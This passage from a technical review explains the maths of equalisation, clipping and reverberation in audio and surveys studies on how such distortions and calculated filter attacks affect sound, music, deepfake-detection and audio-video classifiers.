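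Segmentation might in general be less sensitive to colour than classification, but the evidence is weak. In Afifi and Brown's white-balance test, two segmentation networks lost only 2.3 and 3.1 points of IoU on photographs of everyday scenes, while classifiers lost 10 or 11 points of accuracy on ImageNet. But a third segmentation network, SegNet, had an IoU of only 20.8% on clean photographs and fell to 18.0%, losing 13% of its score, about the same share as AlexNet lost on CIFAR-10.

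Greying whole satellite images would show how much the networks relied on coloured surroundings. Greying one object at a time in everyday photographs, with the rest of the scene left in colour, would show whether ordinary segmentation networks are equally robust.

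## How equalisation, clipping and reverberation change a recording

Equalisation multiplies each frequency of a sound by its own gain, much as a tint multiplies each colour channel of a photograph. Clipping applies the same formula to sound samples as to pixel values. Reverberation mixes earlier parts of a recording into later ones, so it has no counterpart among the colour changes. It is closer to motion blur, which mixes neighbouring pixels.

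### Decibels

Engineers describe the strength of all three operations in decibels, which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. *Units of Amplitude* defines the level of a signal with amplitude $a$, relative to a reference amplitude $a_0$, as

$$d=20\log_{10}\frac{a}{a_0}.$$

Multiplying the amplitude by 1,000 adds 60 decibels. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so 60 decibels is a factor of a million in power. Levels in digital audio are often measured relative to full scale, the largest value the file can hold, so a peak at half of full scale has a level of about −6 decibels.

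Decibels are logarithmic, so multiplying a sound's amplitude by a given factor changes its level by a fixed number of decibels. According to *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound*, the sound pressure from a small source falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A microphone 40 metres from a barking dog therefore receives the bark 12 decibels lower than one 10 metres away. Sound from a long source, such as a busy road, falls by only 3 to 4 decibels per doubling.

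Listeners can notice small changes in level. Smith (2007), in *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications*, writes that a series of half-decibel steps does not sound very smooth, while quarter-decibel steps sound fairly smooth.

### Equalisation

An equaliser has a frequency response $H(f)$, which gives the gain at each frequency $f$. If $X(f)$ is the spectrum of the clean recording, the spectrum of the result is

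$$Y(f)=H(f)\,X(f).$$

A bass control that lowers everything below 200 hertz by 10 decibels has a gain of about 0.32 there and 1 elsewhere. High-pass and low-pass filters are extreme cases, with gains close to zero over part of the range.

In a spectrogram measured in decibels, the multiplication becomes an addition. Let $L_X(t,f)$ be the clean level in time slice $t$ and frequency band $f$. After equalisation, the level is

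$$L_Y(t,f)\approx L_X(t,f)+20\log_{10}|H(f)|.$$

The added term is the same in every time slice, so a classifier's software can largely remove it by subtracting each band's average over the $T$ slices of the recording:

$$\tilde L(t,f)=L(t,f)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}L(s,f).$$

Suppose a short bark in one band has levels of 60, 0, 0 and 0 decibels in four successive slices. The average is 15, and subtracting it from each level gives 45, −15, −15 and −15. If an equaliser lowers the band by 10 decibels, the levels become 50, −10, −10 and −10, and the average becomes 5. Subtracting the new average gives the same four numbers as before.

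The subtraction also discards information about the sound itself. A refrigerator's hum has almost the same level in every slice, so each band ends up close to zero whatever the hum's pitch. Two machines that differ only in their steady hum therefore become hard to tell apart. A growl that fills the whole recording also loses much of the evidence that it is low-pitched. The subtraction removes overall volume too, because a change in volume adds the same offset to every band.

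The offset is only nearly constant, and only when the time slices are much longer than the filter's response to a click. Many spectrograms also merge neighbouring frequencies into wide bands. If the filter's cutoff lies inside a band, the offset varies with which part of the band the sound occupies at that moment. Subtraction can't recover a sound that the filter has pushed below the recorder's own noise, and only centres the noise that remains.

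### Clipping

For sound, a clipping limit applies on both sides of zero, so a limit of 0.5 keeps every sample between −0.5 and 0.5. The effect on the spectrum is easiest to calculate for a sine wave, which contains a single frequency. If the wave has an amplitude of 1, this limit holds it at 0.5 from 30 to 150 degrees of its cycle and at −0.5 from 210 to 330 degrees, so two thirds of its samples are at the limit.

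The result still repeats at the original frequency, so it is a sum of that frequency, called the fundamental, and its whole-number multiples, called harmonics. The even multiples have zero strength because the clipping treats both halves of the wave alike. For odd $n$, the amplitude at $n$ times the original frequency is

$$b_n=\frac{4}{\pi}\left[\int_0^{\pi/6}\sin\theta\,\sin n\theta\,d\theta+\int_{\pi/6}^{\pi/2}0.5\,\sin n\theta\,d\theta\right].$$

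For the fundamental, the two integrals are 0.0453 and 0.4330, which gives $b_1\approx0.609$. For the third harmonic, they are 0.1083 and 0, which gives $b_3\approx0.138$. The third harmonic's amplitude is therefore 0.226 times the fundamental's, or 12.9 decibels lower. The fifth harmonic's amplitude is about 0.028.

Clipping a 400-hertz tone adds components at 1,200 and 2,000 hertz. An equaliser could not produce them, because a silent frequency stays silent whatever gain is applied. Clipping two tones together also adds frequencies that are harmonics of neither, such as 300 and 600 hertz for tones at 400 and 500 hertz. In a digital file, harmonics above half the sampling rate fold back to lower frequencies. At 16,000 samples a second, the third harmonic of a 3,000-hertz tone appears at 7,000 hertz instead of 9,000.

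Clipping also depends on volume. If the sine wave had an amplitude of 0.5 to begin with, the same limit would leave it unchanged. In a real recording, the new frequencies appear only in the loud slices, so subtracting each band's average doesn't remove them.

The strength of clipping can be set in several ways. A fixed limit distorts loud recordings but leaves quiet ones unchanged. Audiomentations, a Python library of audio distortions, can also clip a chosen percentage of samples, which affects every recording. Lhotse, a toolkit for preparing audio data, instead sets how many decibels of gain to apply before the limit, and offers a softer version that flattens the peaks gradually.

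Clipping the same percentage of samples can affect one sound much more than another. In a five-second recording, 1% of the samples amounts to 50 milliseconds. If the only loud sound is a 242-millisecond bark, nearly all the clipping falls on the bark and flattens about a fifth of it. In a recording of a steady engine, the same setting flattens 1% of the sound.

### Reverberation

In a room, a microphone picks up a sound directly and then again after it reflects from the walls and furniture. The room's impulse response $h$ is what the microphone would record after a single instantaneous click. Every sample of a sound sets off its own scaled copy of this response, and the recording is the sum of the copies:

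$$y[n]=\sum_{k} h[k]\,x[n-k].$$

This operation is convolution. For example, the response (1, 0, 0.5) describes a direct sound followed two samples later by one reflection at half strength. Applying it to a sound with the samples (4, 2) gives (4, 2, 2, 1). Real responses contain thousands of samples.

The reverberation time, RT60, is the time a sound takes to decay by 60 decibels after its source stops. If the decay is steady, the level of the tail after $t$ seconds, relative to its starting level, is

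$$-60\,\frac{t}{\mathrm{RT60}}\ \text{decibels}.$$

With an RT60 of 0.5 seconds, the reverberant tail falls by 12 decibels in 0.1 seconds, to about a quarter of its original amplitude. In a hall with an RT60 of 2 seconds, it falls by only 3 decibels in the same time.

Over the whole recording, reverberation multiplies the spectrum by a frequency response, just as equalisation does. The difference is that a room's response usually lasts far longer than one slice of a spectrogram. If slices start every 10 milliseconds and RT60 is 0.5 seconds, the tail loses only 1.2 decibels from one slice to the next, so the energy of a short bark spreads over dozens of slices. Each slice then contains a mixture of present and past sound:

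$$Y(t,f)\approx\sum_{k}H_k(f)\,X(t-k,f),$$

where $H_k(f)$ is the room's response $k$ slices after the direct sound. With only the first term, this would be equalisation. With many terms, the change in level depends on what came before.

If the four slices in the earlier example were 0.1 seconds apart, this room would turn levels of 60, 0, 0 and 0 decibels into roughly 60, 48, 36 and 24. The average is now 42, and subtracting it gives 18, 6, −6 and −18 instead of 45, −15, −15 and −15. No single offset could restore the clean pattern, because the reverberation adds nothing to the first slice but 48 decibels to the second. Slices longer than the tail would make the offset nearly constant again but would be too long to show when the bark happened.

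RT60 does not account for the distance between source and microphone. In the same room, a bark recorded from one metre away is mostly direct sound, while one recorded from across the room is mostly reflections. The environmental sound study defines RT60 in seconds but lists its settings only as percentages, from 25 to 100%, so they are hard to compare with real rooms.

### The Audio Degradation Toolbox

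*The Audio Degradation Toolbox and Its Application to Robustness Evaluation* (Mauch and Ewert, 2013) presented an early standard set of such operations for testing music software. Speech researchers had usually tested only added noise or simple filters. The Matlab toolbox contains 14 units, including clipping, high-pass and low-pass filters, added noise, MP3 compression, changes of speed, and convolution with a measured response. The responses come from three rooms, a smartphone's loudspeaker and microphone, and a record player. Several units shift or stretch time, so each unit can also correct the times of annotated events, such as the beats in a song.

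The user can chain units in a set order with fixed settings. Mauch and Ewert supplied six chains that imitate real situations and used them to test EchoNest, a commercial song identification service. EchoNest recognised all 100 clean test songs.

| Chain | Operations, in order | Songs identified |
|---|---|---:|
| Live recording | Large hall, light noise | 0 |
| Radio broadcast | Dynamic range compression, 2% speed-up | 3 |
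| Smartphone playback | Phone loudspeaker, light noise | 0 |
| Smartphone recording | Phone microphone, dynamic range compression, clipping of 3% of samples, medium noise | 5 |
| Strong MP3 compression | MP3 at 64 kilobits a second | 100 |
| Vinyl | Record player, crackle, wavering speed, light noise | 4 |

Dynamic range compression reduces the difference between loud and soft passages, and is unrelated to MP3 file compression. People could still recognise all the songs easily. However, the service was designed to match a particular recording, so its failures are weak evidence about software that recognises musical content in general.

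Other tests link the errors more clearly to the operations. The live recording chain lowered the median scores of two beat trackers from 0.92 to 0.65 and from 0.94 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mauch and Ewert attribute this to the hall's early reflections, which look like extra note beginnings. Two chord recognition programs lost less in the hall. The share of each song labelled correctly fell from 0.80 to 0.74 for Chordino and from 0.84 to 0.75 for HPA. The smaller loss makes sense because a chord usually lasts much longer than a note's beginning and can survive some smearing in time.

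Smartphone playback reversed the ranking of the two chord recognition programs, with Chordino falling to 0.67 and HPA to 0.36. The phone's loudspeaker strongly weakens frequencies below 500 hertz, so Mauch and Ewert tested high-pass filters alone. HPA fell to 0.29 with the filter set to 400 hertz and to 0.05 at 800 hertz, while Chordino never fell below 0.73. Testing a chain of operations shows whether software works in a given situation, but finding the cause of a failure usually requires testing single operations like these filters.

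### Controlling level, duration and order

An operation can change a recording's volume as well as the property the experimenter wants to test. Peak normalisation, which scales a recording so that its largest sample reaches a chosen value, can make this problem worse. An early version of the toolbox's code, uploaded by matthiasm (2013), peak-normalises the output of most units to 0.999 by default. Suppose a recording of a distant bird peaks at 0.05, and applying a measured loudspeaker response barely changes it. Normalisation then makes it about 26 decibels louder. If the classifier fails, the extra volume may be the cause. A recording that already peaked near 1 would hardly change in volume, so the same setting distorts different recordings differently.

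The code's clipping unit causes a similar confusion because, after clipping, it amplifies the signal so that the clipping limit becomes 0.999. Plain clipping at 0.5 makes the sine wave in the earlier example 4.1 decibels quieter in root-mean-square (RMS) level, which is the square root of the average squared sample. The unit's scaling makes it 1.9 decibels louder than the original instead. The two clipped waves have the same shape, but a classifier that is sensitive to volume may give different answers for them.

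Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, measured how much such steps can change a recording. They scaled recordings to an RMS level of 1, added noise 52 decibels weaker than the sound, and then adjusted the result in different ways. When they restored the original RMS level, the total change was almost the same size as the noise. Clipping at ±1 made the change about 231 to 272 times as large as the noise, and peak normalisation made it about 351 times as large, so nearly all of the change in these two cases came from the adjustment.

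Their printed formula for peak normalisation scales the recording back to its clean peak, which noise this faint would hardly change. A ratio of 351 instead fits scaling to a peak of 1, which would make these recordings about 18 decibels quieter. This uncertainty supports their advice to report exactly how the software sets the gain.

One remedy is to match the RMS level of each distorted recording $y$ to that of its clean version $x$:

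$$y'=y\,\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}{\mathrm{RMS}(y)}.$$

After a filter is applied, Audiomentations can restore the recording's original RMS level or its original loudness in LUFS, a measure that gives more weight to frequencies people hear well. But if the filter removes bass that held 90% of the recording's energy, restoring the RMS level raises everything else by 10 decibels. An experimenter imitating a weak loudspeaker may therefore prefer to keep the loss of volume, and to test the same loss without the filter as a separate condition.

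A gain change can also cause clipping by accident. Raising a recording with a peak of 0.6 by 6 decibels gives a peak of about 1.2, above the full-scale limit of 1. According to Audiomentations, later steps may then clip the sound or wrap it around. Wrapping turns a peak into a sudden drop, because a 16-bit file can't hold a value such as 39,320 and stores −26,216 instead. The environmental sound study raised volume by up to 30 decibels. It found a turning point at 10 decibels, which it attributes to clipping, so its strongest gain settings tested clipping as well as volume.

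A filter that only removes frequencies can still raise the peak. The clipped sine wave peaks at 0.5, but filtering out its harmonics leaves a fundamental that peaks at 0.609. The toolbox's high-pass unit clips any output beyond full scale, so a loud recording can end up both filtered and clipped. Lowering the volume of the clean and distorted versions equally before the test leaves room for the higher peaks.

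Duration needs the same care, because convolving a five-second recording with a half-second room response gives about 5.5 seconds of sound. The toolbox cuts this to the original length, which removes the tail of any sound near the end. Adding half a second of silence to the end of both versions first preserves the tail. Changes of speed need a separate decision because they also alter pitch. The toolbox's radio chain, for example, shortens five seconds to 4.9 and raises every pitch by about 2%.

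An experimenter can add reverberation from a measured or simulated room. A measured response includes the effects of the real furniture and wall materials, but only for the loudspeaker and microphone positions used. Simulation, which Audiomentations offers, lets the experimenter vary room size or distance while keeping everything else fixed, but it simplifies the room. In both cases, the source recordings should contain little reverberation of their own. *VoxEffects* (Zhang, Özer and Yamagishi, 2026), a collection of processed speech, started from recordings made in rooms with almost no reflections.

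Equalisation and reverberation give the same result in either order, apart from rounding, cut-off tails and any normalisation in between, but order matters when one of the operations is clipping. Suppose a recording contains a 100-hertz hum of amplitude 1 and a bird whistle of amplitude 0.1, and it goes through a high-pass filter that removes everything below 200 hertz and a clipper with a limit of 0.5. If the filter comes first, it removes the hum, and the whistle is not clipped. If clipping comes first, it removes the whistle for more than half of each cycle of the hum and creates a 300-hertz harmonic that is stronger than the whistle and passes through the filter.

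Zhang and colleagues tested software that detects which of six studio effects someone has applied to speech. Its average accuracy was 91.6% without other degradation. Noise, file compression and similar faults reduced this to 84.3% when they came before the effects and 78.3% when they came after.

A chain meant to imitate real equipment should follow the path of the sound. The room comes first, then the microphone, then any clipping in the amplifier, and file compression last. Background noise from the room belongs before the clipping. The toolbox's smartphone recording chain adds noise after clipping, so it imitates noise in the phone's electronics better than noise from a street.

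## How audio classifiers fare under these changes

Filters tend to lower the accuracy of audio classifiers more than changes in volume or reverberation do. The evidence comes mainly from recordings of city noise. Tests on music, synthetic speech and video used other distortions, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers set the distortions' strength.

### City sounds

*A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* compared the effects of filters, gain and reverberation on two networks, OpenL3 and YAMNet. Each network turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers from which a simpler program can predict the label. The researchers trained such a program on the embeddings of clean recordings and tested it on those of distorted recordings. HEAR, an earlier comparison of 29 such networks on 19 tasks, placed OpenL3 among the best and YAMNet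 among the worst.

The researchers used about 8,000 clips from UrbanSound8K, which have one label each, and 1,380 from SONYC-UST, which can have several. They distorted every clip at each of these settings:

| Distortion | Settings, mildest first |
|---|---|
| High-pass filter, removes everything below | 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 4,000 hertz |
| Low-pass filter, removes everything above | 8,000, 4,000, 1,600, 800 and 400 hertz |
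| Gain | 3, 6, 10, 20 and 30 decibels |
| Reverberation | 25, 50, 75 and 100% |

Both networks performed better under gain changes and reverberation than under the filters. This did not surprise the researchers, since filters remove information that the other two distortions mostly keep. Their method probably also made reverberation look milder than it is, because they used only one embedding per clip, taken at its loudest moment. The direct sound is usually strongest then, so the long tail of reflections that follows was mostly left out of the test.

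The same filter setting can also affect one network much more than the other. YAMNet takes 16,000 samples a second, so its input has no frequencies above 8,000 hertz, and the mildest low-pass filter removes almost nothing. OpenL3 takes 44,100 samples a second, so the same filter removes nearly two thirds of its frequency range.

OpenL3's accuracy fell more steeply than YAMNet's, but OpenL3 was still the more accurate of the two even at the setting where it did worst. The researchers conclude that OpenL3 is more robust, which is true if robustness is measured by accuracy under distortion rather than by how much accuracy drops.

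The researchers were surprised by how much low-pass filters changed OpenL3's embeddings, and suggested an explanation that they did not test. OpenL3 learned by matching sounds to video frames. Heavily compressed videos often lack high frequencies and have visible flaws in the picture, so the network may have learned to associate missing high frequencies with a flawed picture.

All five gain settings make recordings louder, so the results apply only to louder recordings. The researchers chose gain because microphones are often far from the sounds they record, but distance makes recordings quieter. The strongest settings also cause clipping. At 10 decibels, any recording that peaks above 32% of full scale will clip, and at 30 decibels, any that peaks above 3% will. The turning point at 10 decibels is therefore plausible evidence that clipping matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of clipping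 from that of volume.

### How far the embeddings move

The researchers also measured how far each distortion moved the embeddings, using three measures that need no labels. If $e$ is the embedding of a clean clip and $\hat e$ that of its distorted version, the cosine distance between them is

$$1-\frac{e\cdot\hat e}{\|e\|\,\|\hat e\|}.$$

The cosine distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, the distance between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2. The first measure is the average of this distance over all clips.

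The second, cophenetic correlation distance, compares how the clips group together. A program joins the two most similar clips into a group, then keeps joining the closest clips or groups until all the clips are in one tree. For each pair of clips, it records the distance at which their branches meet. It does this for the clean clips and again for the distorted ones, then computes the correlation $r$ between the two sets of distances. The measure is $1-r$, so it is 0 if the distortion leaves the tree unchanged.

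Fréchet audio distance (FAD), the third measure, ignores individual clips and compares the two clouds of embeddings as wholes. If the clean cloud has mean $\mu_o$ and covariance $\Sigma_o$ (a table of how the numbers vary together), and the distorted cloud has $\mu_p$ and $\Sigma_p$, then

$$\mathrm{FAD}=\|\mu_o-\mu_p\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_o+\Sigma_p-2\sqrt{\Sigma_o\Sigma_p}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the table. With only one number per embedding, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the mean moves from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, FAD is 9 + 1 = 10.

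The three measures can disagree completely:

| What happens to the embeddings | Cosine distance | Tree distance | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every embedding doubles in length | 0 | 0 | Above 0 |
| Every embedding moves by the same amount | Usually above 0 | 0 | Above 0 |
| A bark and a drill swap embeddings | Above 0 | Usually above 0 | 0 |

In the first case, a classifier that scales all embeddings to the same length would give the same answers as before, even though FAD may be large. In the last case, FAD is 0, but a classifier that had labelled both clips correctly would get both wrong.

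FAD followed the loss of accuracy most closely as the distortions grew stronger. This finding is based on the shapes of curves for two networks and two datasets. However, FAD alone was misleading when the researchers compared the networks. On UrbanSound8K, it changed more for OpenL3, while the other two measures changed more for YAMNet, the less accurate network. The researchers therefore recommend reading FAD together with the tree distance.

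Fréchet audio distance (FAD) depends on the scale of the embeddings, so doubling every number in a network's embeddings quadruples its FAD, even if the classifier's answers stay the same. FAD is therefore safer for comparing distortions using one network than for comparing networks. It doesn't need clean and distorted versions of the same clips, so a city that installs new microphones could compare their recordings with those from the old ones, provided that both sets cover similar sounds.

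The classes overlapped in YAMNet's embeddings even before any distortion. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether items lie closer to their own class than to the nearest other class. YAMNet scored −0.14 on clean UrbanSound8K clips, so a typical clip lay closer to another class than to its own. Because of this overlap, a small change can easily alter which clips are neighbours.

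### Music and the search for harmful filters

Music researchers began testing classifiers with small changes to sound in the 2010s because they doubted that high test scores showed the systems could do the task. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) used the term "horse" for a system that appears to solve a problem without solving it. The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' involuntary movements. Sturm examined a neural network for recognising ballroom dance styles such as tango and waltz. It was built with the methods that had won a 2013 contest in recognising Latin music genres with 77.6% accuracy.

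The network's design shows why the choice of distortion matters. Every 5 milliseconds, the software computes a short list of numbers, $m_i$, that describes the spectrum on a logarithmic scale. It then measures how much the music differs from a copy of itself shifted by $l$ steps, using the differences $m_i-m_{i+l}$. An equaliser adds nearly the same list $c$ to every step, and this cancels:

$$(m_i+c)-(m_{i+l}+c)=m_i-m_{i+l}.$$

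Equalisation should therefore barely affect this network, whatever it has learned about dance music, but changing the speed should affect it directly. A beat that repeats every 0.5 seconds gives a close match at a shift of 100 steps. Slowing the music so that the beat repeats every 0.525 seconds moves the match to 105 steps. An experimenter who tested only equalisers could conclude that the network was robust and miss its dependence on tempo.

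In *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014) used equalisation to test three programs that add descriptive tags to music. Each program had to decide whether a piece contains singing. The researchers used 502, 2,349 and 1,677 pieces from three collections and corrected the labels by listening. On the third collection, the first program had an average F-score of about 0.85. The F-score combines how much of a class the program finds with how often it is right when it chooses that class, and a perfect score is 1.

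The researchers' filters split the sound into 96 frequency channels and lowered a random selection of them by up to 20 decibels. To make a program look worse, the researchers applied a random filter to the pieces it had labelled correctly, kept the filter wherever the answer became wrong, and tried new filters on the rest. To make it look better, they did the reverse with the pieces it had labelled incorrectly. They could push all three programs down to random guessing or up to F-scores between 0.89 and 1.0. For every pair of programs, they could also find filters that made either one perform significantly better than the other.

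The filters did not remove the singing. In a listening test, 152 people judged 32 excerpts, half of them filtered, and answered correctly about 98% of the time, with no significant difference between filtered and original excerpts. People could still do the task, which is the requirement for preserving the focal content, though the filters may have been audible.

But the search makes the results far more extreme than those of a typical filter. Suppose a program is right on 85% of pieces and each random filter independently has a 20% chance of reversing its answer. Applying one random filter per piece would lower accuracy to 71%. Trying up to ten filters on each correctly labelled piece, until one reverses the answer, would lower it to 9%. Doing the same on each incorrectly labelled piece instead would raise accuracy to 98%.

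Gouyon and colleagues wanted to know whether the original score was evidence that a program had learned to recognise singing, and they made clear that this was not a robustness test. Any filter that left the singing audible would suit that purpose, but they also required the filters not to shift the distribution of the test data. This is nearly the opposite of LAION-C, which deliberately creates unusual inputs. To check for a shift, they trained simple classifiers to tell training excerpts from test excerpts and used the results to estimate how much the two sets differed. For most filtered sets, the estimate was about the same as for unfiltered ones. But on the third collection it rose from 0.24 and 0.27 in two unfiltered trials to 0.39 after the filters that made a program look worse, so those filters may have shifted that set.

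### Filters calculated to mislead a classifier

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues calculated a filter's gains instead of finding them by trial and error. They tested two networks, CNN14 and PaSST, on environmental sounds, spoken command words and musical instruments. The filter gives each frequency band of the spectrogram its own gain $h_i$, which stays the same for the whole recording. All gains start at 1 and must stay between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If the spectrogram stores amplitudes, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows changes of less than 1 decibel either way, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 allows a cut of 6 decibels or a boost of 3.5.

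The program computes $g_{ij}$, which measures how much the network's error would grow if the value in band $i$ and time slice $j$ increased. It adds these up over the $T$ slices and moves each gain a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction:

$$h_i\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(h_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{T}g_{ij}\Big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps the gain within its limits. The program repeats the step, up to a set number of times, until the network gives a wrong answer.

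Accuracy fell considerably on all three datasets, even when the filters were limited to small changes. The calculated filters lowered accuracy significantly more than those found by random search in every combination of network and dataset except CNN14 on musical instruments. Each filter had only 64 or 128 adjustable gains, far fewer than the number of values an attack can adjust when it changes each one in a spectrogram separately. Training on such filters made PaSST much more resistant to them, but slightly lowered its accuracy on unfiltered audio at the stronger settings and increased training time up to tenfold.

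These results describe the worst case. Even the random search in this study looks for a filter that fools the network, so it does not measure a classifier's average performance. To estimate that average for ordinary microphones, an experimenter would draw one filter per recording from the measured responses of real microphones.

The filters may also be less realistic than they seem, because neighbouring bands can have very different gains, whereas a real microphone's response usually changes gradually with frequency. Dettmer and colleagues suggest limiting future searches to filters that imitate particular devices and rooms. That would bring the worst case closer to real use, although it would still be a worst case. A good score would also not guarantee safety, because a search can miss a harmful filter.

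### Synthetic speech

Detectors of synthetic speech face a different problem, because they may rely on evidence that people cannot hear. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested ten detectors under 18 distortions. Five were networks designed for the task, and five used large general-purpose audio models such as Whisper and HuBERT. The test recordings came from WaveFake, a collection of about 196 hours of synthetic speech made by six programs from recordings of a single speaker. On undistorted recordings, nine detectors were at least 98.7% accurate and the tenth, RawNet2, was 94.2% accurate.

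The distortions included noise and music, filters, echo, changes in pitch and speed, MP3 compression and neural codecs. A neural codec compresses a recording with one neural network and rebuilds it with another. The main comparison used only settings at which the speech scored at least 3 out of 5 on ViSQOL, a program that estimates how similar a distorted recording sounds to the original.

No detector was robust to every change. Most performed well under noise but much worse under compression and changes of pitch or speed. Neural codecs were especially harmful, even when the speech still sounded good. The general-purpose models usually did better than the specialised networks, and larger versions of Whisper did better than smaller ones, though the gains shrank as size increased.

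Echo affected some detectors much more than others. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a ViSQOL score above 4, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 90% for Whisper, from 99.3% to 82.3% for HuBERT, and from 98.7% to 55.8% for Wave2Vec2, leaving it little better than chance. Wave2Vec2BERT, a related model, was among the more resistant.

High-pass filters generally did more harm than low-pass filters. A high-pass filter removes low frequencies and keeps high ones, so this suggests that many detectors depend on low frequencies. Li and colleagues instead interpret the result as showing that many detectors depend on high frequencies. Low-pass filters did more harm to two of the older networks.

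These distortions are less certain to preserve the focal content than those in most tests. A compressed recording contains the same words, but the classifier must judge whether the speech is genuine or synthetic, and compression may erase the traces that distinguish the two. Checking with listeners would not help much, since earlier research cited in the study found people no better than chance at spotting fakes. When a neural codec rebuilds genuine speech, a neural network generates the new waveform, so a detector that calls the result synthetic is not obviously wrong.

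The accuracies may also be higher than a detector would achieve in use. The study reports accuracy at the threshold where a detector accepts fake speech at the same rate as it rejects genuine speech. If the researchers found that threshold separately for each distortion, they used information that a detector in use would not have. For example, if a codec raised every recording's "fake" score by the same amount, a new threshold would restore the old accuracy, but a detector that kept its old threshold might reject nearly all genuine speech.

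### Sound with video

AVROBUSTBENCH, the benchmark by Maharana and colleagues introduced earlier, pairs 15 distortions of the audio with 15 of the picture, each at five severities. Rain, for example, adds drops to the picture and the noise of heavy rain to the audio. The researchers tested several networks on four collections of videos. The table shows percent accuracy on two of these collections, VGGSound (309 classes) and Kinetics-Sounds (32 classes), averaged over all 15 distortions at the highest severity.

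| Network | VGGSound, clean | Distorted | Retained | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Distorted | Retained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UAVM | 65.8 | 27.4 | 42% | 78.1 | 48.1 | 62% |
| CAV-MAE | 65.5 | 35.5 | 54% | 88.1 | 58.2 | 66% |
| EquiAV | 61.9 | 33.8 | 55% | 86.0 | 63.7 | 74% |
| AudioCLIP | 26.8 | 11.1 | 42% | 51.0 | 23.6 | 46% |
| ImageBind | 28.2 | 10.3 | 36% | 52.5 | 26.8 | 51% |
| Wav2CLIP | 24.3 | 5.0 | 21% | 52.7 | 17.3 | 33% |

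The first three networks were trained on labelled videos from these collections. The last three classify each video by comparing it with the class names, so their accuracy on undistorted videos is much lower.

Most of the 15 distortions do more to the sound than change its low-level statistics. Nine add recordings of other sounds (snow, frost, spatter, wind, rain, underwater, concert, crowd, and smoke, which consists of alarms and sirens), and four add artificial noise. At the highest severity, the added sound is as strong as the original. Interference removes content by silencing up to half of the recording. Only compression alters the existing signal without adding or removing sounds. It splits the recording into frequency components and rounds their strengths, to four levels at the highest severity. None of the distortions is a plain filter, clipping or reverberation.

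Added sounds can also make the reference labels incomplete. AudioSet, another of the benchmark's collections, allows several labels per clip and has one for sirens. The smoke distortion adds a siren, so "siren" is a correct label for every clip in which it is audible, but a network that predicts this label usually loses points.

These are CAV-MAE's accuracies at the highest severity, averaged by what happens to the sound:

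| Change to the sound | VGGSound | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (clean video) | 65.5% | 88.1% |
| Compression | 17.3% | 44.9% |
| Artificial noise (four distortions) | 22.5% | 49.6% |
| Added recordings (nine distortions) | 41.2% | 61.1% |
| Random silences | 54.9% | 79.4% |

Compression did the most harm, but the picture changed too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the sound. The researchers therefore also distorted the sound and the picture separately. Averaged over the distortions, CAV-MAE lost 15.0 points on VGGSound when only the sound changed, 9.5 when only the picture changed, and 30.0 when both did. On Kinetics-Sounds, the losses were 7.1, 12.6 and 30.0 points. On both datasets, the combined loss was larger than the sum of the separate ones, likely because the network can rely on the undistorted input when only one changes. Tests that distort only the sound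 would therefore underestimate the effect of a storm, which distorts both.

Thirty volunteers watched 30 VGGSound videos at the highest distortion severity and identified about 89% of them. But they chose from 20 labels, while the networks chose from 309, so the raw figures overstate the gap between people and networks.

### Which distortions do the most harm

The most harmful distortion differs between studies. Filters harmed the classification of city sounds more than gain or reverberation did, while compression and changes of pitch or speed harmed detectors of synthetic speech more than noise did. The ranking of distortions can also change with the model, even when the data and strengths stay the same. With video, CAV-MAE was least accurate under compression, but VideoLLaMA-2, a language model that accepts video and sound, scored 39.9% under compression on VGGSound and 14.8% under shot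 noise, compared with 55.8% on clean videos.

The ranking of distortions can also change with the strengths tested. The city sound study's harshest high-pass filter removes everything below 4,000 hertz, including the whole main band of the dog's bark described at the start. If the highest cutoff had been 200 hertz, most of the bark would have remained, and filters might have ranked below reverberation. There is no natural way to match a percentage of reverberation to a cutoff frequency.

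Two of the studies partly matched the strength of their distortions. In AVROBUSTBENCH, the added noises and recordings have the same power relative to the original sound, so they are roughly as loud as each other, but hiss covers all frequencies while a siren leaves many of them clear. The speech study required a minimum ViSQOL score, which excludes badly damaged recordings. But a distortion that scores just above 3 is still harsher by that measure than an echo that scores above 4, so the finding that a mild echo can make a detector fail is more informative than the overall ranking.

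The best-supported finding is that filters hurt classifiers of everyday sounds more than reverberation did, because the listeners in *From sound to source* showed the same order. The classifiers probably lost some of their accuracy under filters because the filters had removed information from the recording. The order does not hold for synthetic speech, where some detectors failed under an echo that would hardly bother listeners.

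None of these studies tested clipping separately from other changes, so it cannot be ranked with confidence. An experimenter could clip each recording at several limits, restore its original loudness, and test both people and classifiers on the resulting recordings. The experimenter could then fairly compare how much accuracy the classifiers lose under clipping, filters and reverberation, using settings at which people did equally well.

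## What a fall in accuracy shows about the classifier

Researchers often take a fall in accuracy under a distortion as evidence of how a classifier recognises things. If a network fails on tinted photographs, for example, they may conclude that it was relying on colour. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The distortion preserved the focal content.
2. It changed only low-level statistics.
3. The classifier's accuracy fell.
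4. Therefore, the classifier relied on those statistics.

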